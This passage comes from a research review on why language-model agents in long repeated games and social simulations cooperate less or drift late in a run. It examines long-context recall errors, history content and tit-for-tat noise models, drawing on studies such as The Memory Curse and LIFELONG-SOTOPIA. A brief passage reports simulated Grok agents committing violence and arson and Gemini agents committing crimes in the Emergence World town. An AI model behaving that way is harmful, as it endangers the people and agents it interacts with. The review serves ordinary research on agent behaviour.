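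Telling models to forget a category's earlier values raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered just before the instruction. Models could correctly state that the answer was at the end of the stream and still give the wrong answer. Reasoning step by step helped in only one of four comparisons.

Only a fake exchange, inserted 120 updates before the end, worked well. In it, the user asked for the current values, the assistant answered, and the user started a new task. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. An agent's program could mark old rounds as finished in a similar way, but the agent might then ignore an old defection that still mattered.

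Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, attributes errors in recalling updated values to attention dilution, because attention has no built-in way to switch off an entry that a later one has replaced. With an added component that learns to suppress outdated entries, the model recalled 97% of current values with 10 levels of interference, while the ordinary methods stayed below 18%. The model had only 793,000 parameters, so it's unclear whether the component would work in a model large enough to be useful.

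### First and latest values compared

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for the first and latest values in the same kind of stream. With 3 values per category, the models gave the latest value correctly 94% of the time and did equally well on the first. With 300, accuracy fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model was better overall at recalling the first value. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, with new material disrupting their memory of old material.

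Chattaraj and Raj found that 56% of errors about the latest value were older values from the same category, fewer than 1% came from a different category, and 0.2% were invented. Wang and Sun found many more invented values when interference was high. A possible reason is that Chattaraj and Raj excluded sessions in which a model answered for fewer than half the categories, which may have removed the worst breakdowns.

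More than 97% of wrong answers carried no sign of doubt, but nearly half gave no value at all, which a program can easily detect. Most of the rest stated a real but outdated value as if it were current. An agent that made this second kind of error about its partner would have no reason to check the log again.

The averages don't show how much results varied. With 200 or more values per category, accuracy in recalling the latest value tended to be either above 85% or below 5%, depending on the stream. Models also differed widely on a combined score for recalling the latest value. Out of a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, GPT-5 scored 99 and OpenAI's o1 scored 22.

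Some individual scores look odd. A score of 22 is about what a model would get if it were perfect with 3 values and failed completely with 10 or more, which seems too sudden a drop for memory loss. Llama 3.2 3B recalled none of the first values when there were 3 per category, but 76% when there were 300. Problems with the answer format could explain these results, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one model's score.

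### Do models recall moves in a game?

A game log should be easier to read than these streams. Its lines are usually numbered by round, and in a two-player game the latest move is always on the last line. Moves are also short, whereas when Wang and Sun used values made of ten words joined together, every model scored below 40% after only 20 updates.

Because there are only two possible moves, an old entry often gives the right answer by luck. Suppose that with probability $q$ an agent mistakes a randomly chosen old move for the latest one, and that the partner cooperated in a share $c$ of past rounds. Then

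$$P(\text{miss a new defection}) = qc, \qquad P(\text{miss a new cooperation}) = q(1-c).$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $c = 0.95$, the agent misses 9.5% of defections and only 0.5% of cooperative moves. Interference would therefore do most harm when a partner changes its behaviour. The agent would seem too trusting towards a long-time cooperator that has started to defect, and too unforgiving towards a defector that has started to cooperate.

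Very few studies have directly tested whether current models can recall an opponent's moves in a long game, though Fontana and colleagues did so with comprehension questions. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can pick out one of eight identical requests in a very long conversation, but a 300-round game may be harder because its log contains 300 nearly identical lines.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B play a repeated game with two actions. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover each of the opponent's earlier moves from the model's internal activity at round 15. The probes learned to recover the first and latest moves fastest and those from the middle rounds slowest. This resembles the U-shaped curve in *Lost in the Middle*, but over a history of only 14 short lines. The probes' learning speed measures how accessible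 a move is inside the model, which may differ from what the model would answer if asked.

Sobotka and colleagues also compared how the models updated their beliefs about their opponents with the updates Bayes' theorem prescribes. The correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and Llama's internal beliefs changed too little in response to new evidence. Ten rounds take up only a few hundred tokens, so a long context does not explain this late-run change.

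Better memory might not have improved the models' play much, because an agent can understand its partner correctly and still choose badly. The models would have earned more in about 95% of games if they had chosen the best response to their own beliefs, as read out by the probes.

Other experiments don't test recall over long histories because they show the model only a few rounds. The games in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) last 30 rounds, but the model sees only the last ten. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) also shows ten, partly to approximate human working memory and partly to save time and money. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, collected almost 32,000 written explanations of moves in the prisoner's dilemma. These would be useful for checking recall, but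 matches averaged only about nine rounds even in the tournaments where they ran longest.

### The 400-step ledger

A bookkeeping task provides better evidence about memory over hundreds of steps. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records, one per message. Each record contained a four-character code, two numbers to add and a random string to copy. The model also had to keep a running count of the records and flag any code it had already seen. Its answers, including the wrong ones, stayed in the context.

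Before step 200, the model wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new codes as already seen. After step 200, it wrongly flagged 39 of 3,740. A rerun on a second machine produced 1 such error before step 200 and 56 after it. The model also missed real repeats, but its miss rate for codes last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier did not rise late in the run. It missed 20 of 80 repeats from 150 steps back and 8 of 80 from 300 steps back.

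The model's count was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. Counting is easy here because the model can read its previous number and add one. When Serval added 10 to a number in the model's earlier output, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A reminder of the true count before each message corrected the count within two steps. Putting irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in every run but did not clearly change the model's addition or copying.

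The false alarms are consistent with interference from a growing store of codes, but the design can't confirm this. Run duration, context length and the number of codes seen all increase together, and repeats from 150 or 300 steps back can only happen late. The main results also come from one small model, Qwen3-8B, run in compressed form and without step-by-step reasoning on a single artificial task. Larger models in the same family did much better. After step 173, the rate of first duplicate-recognition errors was about 8 times lower for the 14-billion-parameter model than for Qwen3-8B, and about 28 times lower for the 32-billion-parameter one.

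A false alarm in the ledger is a bit like remembering a betrayal that never happened, but this is only an analogy. Serval's model had to judge whether a code was new, and the task had no payoffs and no partner to retaliate against.

Serval also tried putting a list of all the codes seen so far before each record. On the second machine, this cut duplicate-recognition errors by about three-quarters, but the count was wrong in all 20 runs. Giving an agent a list of its partner's past moves could likewise help with one task and disrupt another, so an experimenter should measure performance on both.

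### What misreadings do to tit-for-tat

Even rare misreadings can ruin cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. Suppose each player misreads the other's last move with probability $e$, independently in every round, and let $p_n$ be the chance that a player cooperates after $n$ rounds. The player cooperates next if its partner cooperated and it read the move correctly, or if its partner defected and it misread the move:

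$$p_{n+1} = (1-e)\,p_n + e\,(1-p_n).$$

Subtracting $\tfrac12$ from both sides gives

$$p_{n+1} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p_n - \tfrac12\right).$$

Both players start by cooperating, so $p_0 = 1$ and

$$p_n = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$, each player misreads only about one move in 100 rounds, but the chance of cooperation is 0.68 after 50 rounds and 0.57 after 100.

| Chance of misreading a move | After 10 rounds | After 50 | After 100 | After 500 |
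|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Chance that a tit-for-tat player cooperates with another tit-for-tat player.*

One error does so much damage because each player copies the other's last move. If Ann misreads a cooperative move, she defects. In the next round, Bob copies her defection while Ann goes back to cooperating. They then take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake, which leads to either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

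In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally common. With the usual payoffs, each player then averages

$$\frac{3 + 0 + 5 + 1}{4} = 2.25$$

points a round instead of 3. Over the first 100 rounds with $e = 0.01$, each earns about 262 points on average, compared with 300 if neither ever makes a mistake.

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. This happens because, by the formula, cooperation approaches 50% for any $e$ strictly between 0 and 1, although a smaller $e$ delays the decline.

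Cooperation can be much lower late in a run than at the start even when the players' memory is as good as it was in round 1, so a falling cooperation rate is not enough to show long-context decline.

### When errors become more frequent

If the chance of a misreading changes from round to round, the formula becomes

$$p_n = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-2e_i).$$

If the error rate rises steadily from almost zero to 2% over 100 rounds, averaging about 1%, the chance of cooperation is 0.80 after 50 rounds and 0.56 after 100. The chance at round 100 is almost the same as with a constant 1% error rate, but cooperation falls slowly at first and fastest around round 50, rather than fastest at the start.

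Serval's false-alarm rates rise more sharply. If they were rates of misreading a partner, cooperation would still be at 0.95 after 200 rounds but would drop to 0.66 by round 250 and 0.51 by round 400, so an observer would see a stable partnership break down in the middle of the game.

A more direct way to tell the two apart is to measure how often a player fails to copy its partner's last move. If tit-for-tat players make errors at a constant rate, this frequency stays the same throughout the game even as cooperation falls. If it rises, either the players' memory is getting worse or they are no longer playing tit-for-tat. Asking them what their partner's last move was can help determine which.

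Grim trigger could have a rising error rate even if a model reads each line equally well in round 10 and round 400. Suppose the player rereads the whole log every round and has a small chance $f$ of seeing a defection in any line where there was none. Its chance of at least one false alarm in round $n$ is about

$$1 - (1-f)^{n-1}.$$

With $f = 0.0001$, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% in round 11 and 1% in round 101. One false alarm can end cooperation for good, because the player defects and a partner with the same strategy responds to that real defection by defecting too.

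### Forgiving strategies

Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity. A generous tit-for-tat player cooperates with probability $g$ even when it believes that its partner has just defected. If both players do this, the chance of cooperation settles at

$$p^* = \frac{g + (1-g)e}{1 - (1-g)(1-2e)}.$$

With an error rate of 1% ($e = 0.01$), forgiving one defection in ten brings cooperation to 92% and the average payoff to 2.92. Forgiving one in three brings cooperation to 98% and the average payoff to 2.98, and players that do this still cooperate 86% of the time when the error rate is 10%.

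A partner can exploit an agent that forgives too often. If the agent forgives a defection with probability $g$, a partner that defects once and then cooperates earns 5 points in the first round and an average of $3g$ in the second, compared with a total of 6 points for cooperating in both. Defecting gains the partner points if $5 + 3g > 6$, so $g$ should be no higher than one third. This calculation ignores misreadings and assumes that both players value future points as much as present ones.

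Forgiveness also makes recall errors harder to detect. A generous agent with a poor memory may cooperate nearly all the time, while a strict agent with a much better memory ends up cooperating 50% of the time. Comparing two models' cooperation rates is therefore a poor way to tell which one remembers better.

### Human memory in repeated games

People also misremember what their partners did. In *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011) showed 216 participants a series of simulated partners who cooperated or defected at random, and paid the participants for recalling each partner's last action. They were wrong 9.5% of the time with 5 partners, 22.5% with 10 and 24% with 15, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

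Whether participants had met each partner 5, 10 or 15 times made no difference. The language models were much worse at recalling the latest value in a category when it had more old values. The comparison is imperfect because 15 meetings is far fewer than the hundreds of updates that caused models the most trouble. But it suggests that people lose track of what a partner did mostly because of other partners, while a model may also lose track because of that partner's own earlier actions.

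Theorists often model memory errors as mix-ups between partners. In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, players in two simultaneous games sometimes swap what happened in one with what happened in the other. Language models rarely made this kind of mistake in Chattaraj and Raj's experiment, where under 1% of errors came from the wrong category. It may be more realistic to assume that a language model confuses different rounds with the same partner.

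Stevens and colleagues then put the human error rates into a simulation of nine strategies, in which successful strategies spread until one took over. Always-defect won 83% of the simulations and grim trigger won the other 17%. Only 6% of interactions involved cooperation, and still only 13% did with the error rates from the five-partner condition.

Generous tit-for-tat was among the losing strategies. Forgiveness works well between two players who both forgive, but these populations began with players who always defected, and pairs met for only ten rounds. The result shows that forgetting can be disastrous for cooperation in a mixed population, but it is less relevant to two agents that play each other for hundreds of rounds.

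Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that noise also made human players cooperate less with a partner who played strict tit-for-tat.

Memory problems can also lead people to change strategy. In an experiment described by Stevens and colleagues, Milinski and Wedekind (1998) gave half their participants a memory task between rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Those without the task seemed to use a strategy based on the last two moves, while those with it used something simpler, closer to tit-for-tat. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) reports that having to update other information in memory impaired people's use of strategy, but just holding it in memory did not. If agents react the same way, changing to a simpler strategy late in a run could be a sensible response to unreliable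 memory.

Forgetting may sometimes increase cooperation, because people can't punish a defection they don't remember. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, people in larger groups cooperated more but reciprocated less. A model in which people had almost forgotten a partner's choice after about ten trials explained this slightly better than one in which larger groups made people kinder.

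Accurate memory can also make people less cooperative. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students play 150 rounds in groups of eight, with a randomly chosen, anonymous partner each round. The screen showed both players' choices from their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings, so nobody had to remember them. Cooperation fell to about 10% when players saw no history. It peaked at about 60% when they saw two past meetings and was significantly lower when they saw four.

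Ma and colleagues explain this by saying that people react more strongly to a past defection than to past cooperation. A longer record is more likely to contain a defection, and it keeps each one in view for longer. Their participants could read every entry on the screen, so the lower cooperation with four meetings was a response to what the record contained. The same could be true of language models, including those that cooperated less when Liu and colleagues showed them longer histories.

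## Changing strategy in repeated games and social simulations

The clearest early example of an agent changing strategy late in a game comes from Fontana and colleagues (2024), who matched Llama 2 against an opponent that defected in every round. Cooperating earned 0 points a round and defecting earned 1. Llama 2 settled into steady defection after 5 to 10 rounds. It kept defecting until the end when its prompt contained only the last 10 rounds, but when the prompt contained the full log of the game, it began to cooperate again, and after round 50 it cooperated every time.

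Long-context decline fits this result better than the other explanations do. Every line of the log showed the opponent defecting, and most showed Llama 2 defecting too, so either responding sensibly to the log or simply copying it would have led to more defection. The final round was also known in advance, which was another reason to defect. Deletion can't be the cause, because the agent that played well was the one with the shortened log.

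The comparison comes unusually close to isolating the effect of length. Showing an agent more rounds normally changes the content as well, but ten defections and eighty defections support the same conclusion about this opponent. However, only the full log included Llama 2's own cooperative moves from the opening rounds, which the model may have copied. By round 50 the log was roughly 1,500 tokens long, which is tiny by current standards but more than a third of Llama 2's context window.

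Fontana and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 could read the game log in three separate games against a random opponent. In every round, they asked it about the rules, each player's move in each earlier round, and the running totals. Its accuracy on most types of question was between 0.8 and 1.0, though it had counted moves and points badly until the researchers added the totals to the prompt. These scores suggest that Llama 2 could usually find a given move, and that its trouble lay in using what it found. But the scores are averages over whole games, so they don't show whether accuracy dropped after round 50.

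Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 leans towards cooperation and is poor at drawing conclusions from long prompts. If so, declining long-context performance would push an agent back towards its default behaviour, and a model that is less cooperative by default would defect more late in a game. Only Llama 2 showed the effect, however. Llama 3 kept defecting even with the full log in its prompt. GPT-3.5 was slower to start defecting, but the number of rounds it could see made no difference.

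### The Memory Curse

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which agents that saw more of the past cooperated less. They tested seven models with downloadable weights, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B. Copies of the same model played one another, with three runs for each history length. There were four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma, with 200 points each for mutual cooperation and 100 each for mutual defection.
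- A trust game, with 10 points each for mutual cooperation and 4 each for mutual defection. A player that defects alone can earn 20.
- A public goods game, in which three players each keep a point or put it in a pot. The pot grows by half and the players split it equally.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims differ, both get the lower amount, and then the higher claimant loses 2 points and the lower claimant gains 2. Claiming 5 counts as cooperation.

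The steepest fall in the prisoner's dilemma was GPT-OSS-20B's, from 92.1% cooperation with two visible rounds to 20.6% with 80.

| Model and game | 1 round visible | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 72.5 | 75.4 | 50.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
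| Llama-3.3-70B, trust | 100.0 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B, trust | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust | 100.0 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 98.3 |

*Percentage of moves that were cooperative.*

Much of the drop in cooperation happens while the log is still far too short for its length to be the cause. GPT-OSS-20B lost most of its cooperation when the number of visible rounds rose from two to five, which added only three lines. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B went from always cooperating to cooperating half the time after a single line of about 15 tokens was added to the log.

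The count of 18 affected settings out of 28 also covers a wide range of results. Liu and colleagues counted a setting as affected unless cooperation stayed at 95% or above, so the 18 include Mistral's drop from 37.8% to 34.8%. (They counted Qwen's trust game as unaffected, although cooperation dipped to 90.2%.) In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated when they could see at least one past round. Results also varied widely between runs of the same setting. In the public goods game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-4-Scout averaged 45.8% cooperation, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

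#### Did cooperation fall during the runs?

Varying the history length compares one run with another. It doesn't directly compare early rounds with late ones, which is what a late-run change requires. But the payoff tables in *The Memory Curse* contain an indirect answer, because they give two averages for each setting. One is the plain average per round, $A$. The other, $D$, gives each round 1% less weight than the round before. In a 500-round game, the first 100 rounds make up 20% of the plain average and about 64% of the weighted one. If $E$ is the typical payoff in the first 100 rounds and $F$ the typical payoff in the last 400, then

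$$A \approx 0.20E + 0.80F, \qquad D \approx 0.64E + 0.36F.$$

Solving these for the trust game gives the following estimates.

| Model | Visible rounds | First 100 rounds | Last 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

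*Estimated points per round. Mutual defection earns 4.*

These estimates are rough because they treat the payoff as constant within each block. With 80 visible rounds, all three models seem to have done reasonably well early on and then ended up close to permanent mutual defection, while with two visible rounds they stayed roughly level. The change in this case came late in the run, but in other settings the collapse must have come almost at once. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's 4% in the public goods game is equivalent to full cooperation for 20 rounds out of 500.

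#### A drop without any forgetting

An agent with a perfect memory could behave this way. Suppose it defects whenever it can see a defection by its partner in the last $k$ rounds, and the partner cooperates except for accidental defections in a share $\varepsilon$ of rounds. The chance that the agent cooperates is the chance that the visible log is clean:

$$P(\text{cooperate}) = (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

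With accidents in 2% of rounds, the agent cooperates 96% of the time when it sees two rounds, 82% when it sees 10 and 20% when it sees 80. If both players follow this rule and can see at least two rounds, one accident ends cooperation for good. (Recall errors can also ruin cooperation between tit-for-tat players, but this agent makes none.)

The models' written reasoning shows a similar pattern. With two rounds of history visible, Gemma-3-12B switched to cooperation in round 3 of a trust game to break a run of defections. With 80 rounds visible, it wrote in round 256 that its opponent always defected and that there was no reason to change. This described the log accurately, but the opponent was another copy of Gemma, presumably reading much the same log and drawing the same conclusion.

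Liu and colleagues also paired players with different memories. In the trust game, one copy of a model saw two rounds of history and the other saw 80. The copy with the longer history cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Llama-4-Scout, for example, cooperated in 32.3% of rounds with the short history and 4.2% with the long one. Worse luck with partners can't explain the gap, because both copies played in the same game. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content, since an 80-round history holds more old defections than a two-round one. Role could also contribute to the gap, because player 1 had the short memory in every reported pairing and this game's payoffs depend on the player's role.

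The results for groups of three are less consistent. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's groups cooperated 47.4% of the time when everyone saw two rounds, 28.2% with one long-memory player and 15.9% with two. Liu and colleagues describe this as distrust spreading through the group. But Llama-4-Scout's mixed groups cooperated more than its groups of short-memory players, at 88.7% and 90.1% compared with 82.6%.

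### Replacing the records

The most informative experiment in *The Memory Curse* keeps the length of the log fixed and changes what it contains. Liu and colleagues call it memory sanitisation, and it works like this:

1. Two copies of a model play the trust game, and each always sees a log of 80 rounds.
2. Before every move, the program fills the first $80 - X$ lines with invented rounds in which both players cooperated and earned 10 points.
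3. It fills the last $X$ lines with the most recent real rounds.
4. The players move, the result becomes the newest real line, and the oldest real line drops out.

Each run lasts 500 rounds. With $X = 80$ the log is entirely real, and with $X = 2$ it contains 78 invented rounds.

| Real rounds in the log | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-4-Scout | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
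| 80 | 9.5 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| 40 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 31.6 | 11.6 | 28.5 |
| 20 | 24.8 | 18.4 | 53.8 | 45.6 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 32.7 |
| 2 | 84.0 | 36.3 | 97.4 | 87.9 | 45.4 |

*Percentage of moves that were cooperative, with 80 lines in the log throughout.*

Cooperation returned, but much less in GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral than in the other models. The log had 80 lines in every row, so its length can't explain the differences between rows.

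An even stronger comparison is with the earlier runs in which agents saw only two real rounds. The agents with 78 invented rounds saw the same amount of real play plus nearly 1,200 tokens of extra text. All five models cooperated more with the extra text, and Llama-3.3-70B went from 50.8% to 97.4%. They should have cooperated less if extra text were harmful in itself. The invented cooperation encouraged the agents to cooperate, though, which could hide a small harmful effect of length.

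A variant in the traveller's dilemma used invented rounds that mixed full cooperation with full defection, in proportions based on the models' actual play. With two real rounds in the log, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after a purely cooperative history and 3.1% after a mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout almost always cooperated after either history. Some other averages in this variant are noisy, with standard deviations of up to 52 points.

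Liu and colleagues conclude that the content of the history causes the drop. They are almost certainly right for logs of the length they tested, but 80 bare rounds take up only about 1,200 tokens. The experiment can't show what would happen at 100,000 tokens, where many models recall less and reason worse. A log that included both players' reasoning would reach that length in about 160 rounds, and repeating the sanitisation test with such logs would show whether length matters at that scale.

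The test also doesn't show how the content affects the agent's choices. The agent might treat 78 rounds of cooperation as evidence that its partner is trustworthy, or it might just continue the pattern of its own moves. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the agent an invented history in which it always cooperated and its partner always defected. An agent that copies its own moves would keep cooperating, while one that responds to its partner would stop.

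### What the written reasoning shows

Liu and colleagues counted words in 378,000 pieces of reasoning. As the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80, words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common, but words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers also calculated what share of the relevant vocabulary was about the future ("future", "long-term") rather than the past or caution ("pattern", "risk"). With 80 visible rounds, the future-related share was 0.504 in settings where cooperation held and 0.340 where it fell.

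The vocabulary evidence is weaker than the sanitisation test. A model that has decided to defect will write less about mutual benefit, so its vocabulary may be a result of the choice. Words like "pattern" and "consistently" count as backward-looking, but any model with 80 rounds in its context has more patterns to mention. One of Llama-4-Scout's most cooperative explanations also uses this language, stating that both players have "consistently chosen action A3".

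The share of explanations that mention defection is a more useful measure for judging memory. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and some other models referred to defection in up to about 90% of their explanations and still cooperated at high rates, so they hadn't overlooked the defections in the log. By round 500 of one public goods game, however, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning had shrunk to a copy of the log's last line, followed by the same move again. That looks like pattern-matching, though it is a single example.

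To test whether forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation, the team fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of it from the public goods game. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, without looking at the move. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation then rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game, and also rose in the three games that were not part of the training:

| Game | Before | After |
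|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Trust | 34.8 | 100.0 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 |

This shows that a model can cooperate with 80 rounds of history in its prompt, which is further evidence that length is not the cause. It is weaker evidence of forward-looking reasoning. About 98% of the examples that passed the filter for style ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned simply to cooperate. A model that always cooperates would get the same scores against copies of itself. A few games against an opponent that keeps defecting would show whether the tuned model still protects itself.

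The last experiment removed the written reasoning and asked models for only their move. With 80 visible rounds of the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round without reasoning and in 6.9% of rounds with it. The log was the same length in both conditions, so here too length alone isn't enough to produce the collapse in cooperation. But Liu and colleagues chose, for each model, the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation the most. In other cases, removing reasoning sometimes reduced cooperation. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

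Cooperation also collapsed in the GPT-OSS models without written reasoning. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation fell from 90.6% with two visible rounds to 1.6% with 80. These are reasoning models, and the prompt only told them not to explain their answers, so they may still have reasoned before answering.

### Forty social episodes

A run made of conversations is closer to a long context than a log of moves is. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025), pairs of agents played the same two characters through 40 short social episodes, such as choosing a film or asking for a donation. Each character had a private goal in each episode. In the basic version, each agent's prompt contained everything from the earlier episodes, including the old scenarios and its own old goals, so the context grew steadily.

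GPT-4 gave each agent a score out of 10 for achieving its goal and another for believability, meaning how natural and true to character it was. At first GPT-4 was too generous about believability, mostly in later episodes, where the context was longer. (The judge seems to have had the same problem as the agents.) Goel and Zhu therefore added a checklist of eight faults, such as repeating sentences, adopting the other character's personality or opening with talk that belonged to an earlier episode. The final score was

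$$\text{believability} = \max(\text{first score} - 5 \times \text{faults},\ 0),$$

so two faults reduced even a perfect 10 to zero. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4 on 78 to 90% of the sampled episodes, depending on the fault.

Both scores fell over the 40 episodes for all three models tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1). GPT-4o did worst, with a steep drop in believability within the first few episodes. The harsh penalty probably exaggerates the fall in believability but doesn't affect the goal scores. Agents confused their identity with their partner's and pursued goals from earlier episodes. Someone who saw only the latest conversation could easily mistake this for a change of mind.

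Goel and Zhu then replaced the full transcripts with a 200- to 300-word summary of each episode, covering what had happened, which negotiating tactics had worked and what the agent had learned about the other character. With these summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 kept near-perfect scores throughout, and Llama 3.1's scores declined much less. So the agents did worse because of something in the full transcripts, not because the later episodes were too hard or because they had played many episodes.

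The long memories may have hurt performance through their length, or through interference from the many similar scenes and outdated goals they contained. In one test, GPT-4o did best with summaries limited to 300 words, somewhat worse with 50 and much worse with 1,000. After 39 episodes, those limits allow roughly 16,000, 3,000 and 52,000 tokens of memory, respectively. A 1,000-word summary has room for everything useful in a 300-word one, so the extra text must have done harm. But nobody tried 1,000-word summaries padded with neutral material, which would have helped separate the effect of length from that of content.

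Human participants, each playing opposite a model, kept high scores on both measures across all the episodes. They also used what they had learned in earlier episodes. In episode 2, one participant's partner offered pizza and promised to alternate films. In a similar argument 30 episodes later, the participant made the same offer and won.

The models with summaries looked almost as good until Goel and Zhu added five episodes that depended on earlier ones, such as persuading a friend who had disliked driving on the last road trip to share the driving on the next. The models stayed believable, but their goal scores dropped to between 6.6 and 6.9, while the human participants' scores held up. GPT-4o with no memory scored 5.9, one point lower than with summaries. The models made little use of the past when an episode required it, so in the ordinary episodes the summaries may have helped mainly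 by keeping old material out of the context.

*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* provides the best evidence in this area that a growing context makes agents behave differently towards a partner late in a run. However, its models date from 2024, and later models are far better at finding the right item among similar ones.

### Newer models in longer simulations

Simulations from 2026 use newer models and often run longer, but few vary the length of the context. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) left groups of ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Every town had the same rules and roles, and only the models differed. The ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed no crimes and all survived. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents all died within four days, after a burst of violence and arson.

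In the Gemini 3 Flash town, the total number of crimes rose in almost a straight line, so the crime rate was nearly the same late in the run as it was early on. In a town with a mixture of models, the total rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but only three of the ten were alive at the end, which could also explain the levelling off. Agents in these towns have to retrieve old events from a separate memory, so day 15 doesn't necessarily involve a longer context than day 5.

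The program can also determine when an agent changes. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave 25 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents written identities, which they could revise only after accumulating enough important memories to trigger reflection. The first revisions came at step 19 on average with the trigger set at 40, step 27 with it set at 80, and step 35 with it set at 150. Only eight agents changed across these three runs, so the averages are uncertain, but the design would produce this order even without a decline in performance. Every prompt included the original identity, so the agents hadn't lost it.

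Deaths also distort the results of this simulation. In one set of three longer runs, 3 of 75 agents survived to the end, so comparing early and late behaviour would mostly mean comparing a full population with a few survivors.

Other changes happen too early for a long context to matter. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), agents with assigned values talk to one another over many conversations. The share of agents with traditional, survival-oriented values grew from 10.3% at the start to 18.4% with GPT-4o and 37.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 1.9% of GPT-4o agents and 3.9% of Gemini agents changed their values between their first two conversations and their full history, even by the stricter of two criteria, so most of the shift had evidently happened by the second conversation. Similarly, *CoopEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 often defects in the first round of two of the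 paper's games.

In the prisoner's dilemma, results by round mostly show stable play. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation between 89% and 95% through all 15 rounds when players don't know how long the game will last. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated at consistently high rates. With a fixed opponent, Llama was more cooperative than people for most of the game but ended close to the human rate. Without a test of Llama's memory, we can't tell whether this late change came from declining performance or was a reasonable response to its opponent.

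People often stop cooperating near a known last round, and over several games they learn to do so earlier. *SODE* (2026) looks for this in language models by recording the round of the first defection in a series of 10-round games. If that round moves earlier from one game to the next, the agents are probably learning to anticipate the end. A single average for late rounds would not distinguish this learning from declining performance in long contexts.

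Behaviour can also improve with time. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents have to share information to finish their tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 15 tasks in runs of 10 rounds and 80 in runs of 30, so its rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 tasks per round. It also needed fewer than half as many messages per task in the longer runs. The models that cooperated best from the start did equally well in short and long runs. For o3, the benefit of getting used to working together outweighed any harm from the longer context over 30 rounds.

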